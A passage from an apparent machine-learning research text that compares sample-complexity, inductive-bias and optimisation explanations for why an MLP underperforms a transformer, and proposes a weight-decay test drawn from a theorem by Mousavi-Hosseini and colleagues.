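| Sample complexity | Close to the transformer | Fits the training text but does worse on new text, with a gap that shrinks as the collection grows |
| Inductive bias | Close to the transformer | Fits the training text but does worse on new text, unless it starts like an untrained transformer |
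| Optimisation | Close to the transformer | Fits even the training text badly, with results that depend on the optimiser, learning rate and random start |

The predictions for sample complexity and inductive bias can both come true, since a better bias reduces the number of examples a network needs. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' theorem suggests a more specific test. Suppose the MLP starts from the transformer's solution and continues training by plain gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights and fewer training texts than the MLP has inputs. The penalty should slowly erase the first-layer weights in directions that no training text covers. The MLP's loss would stay low on the training texts but rise on new ones. Without the penalty, those weights would not change, so the MLP should keep more of the transformer's solution.
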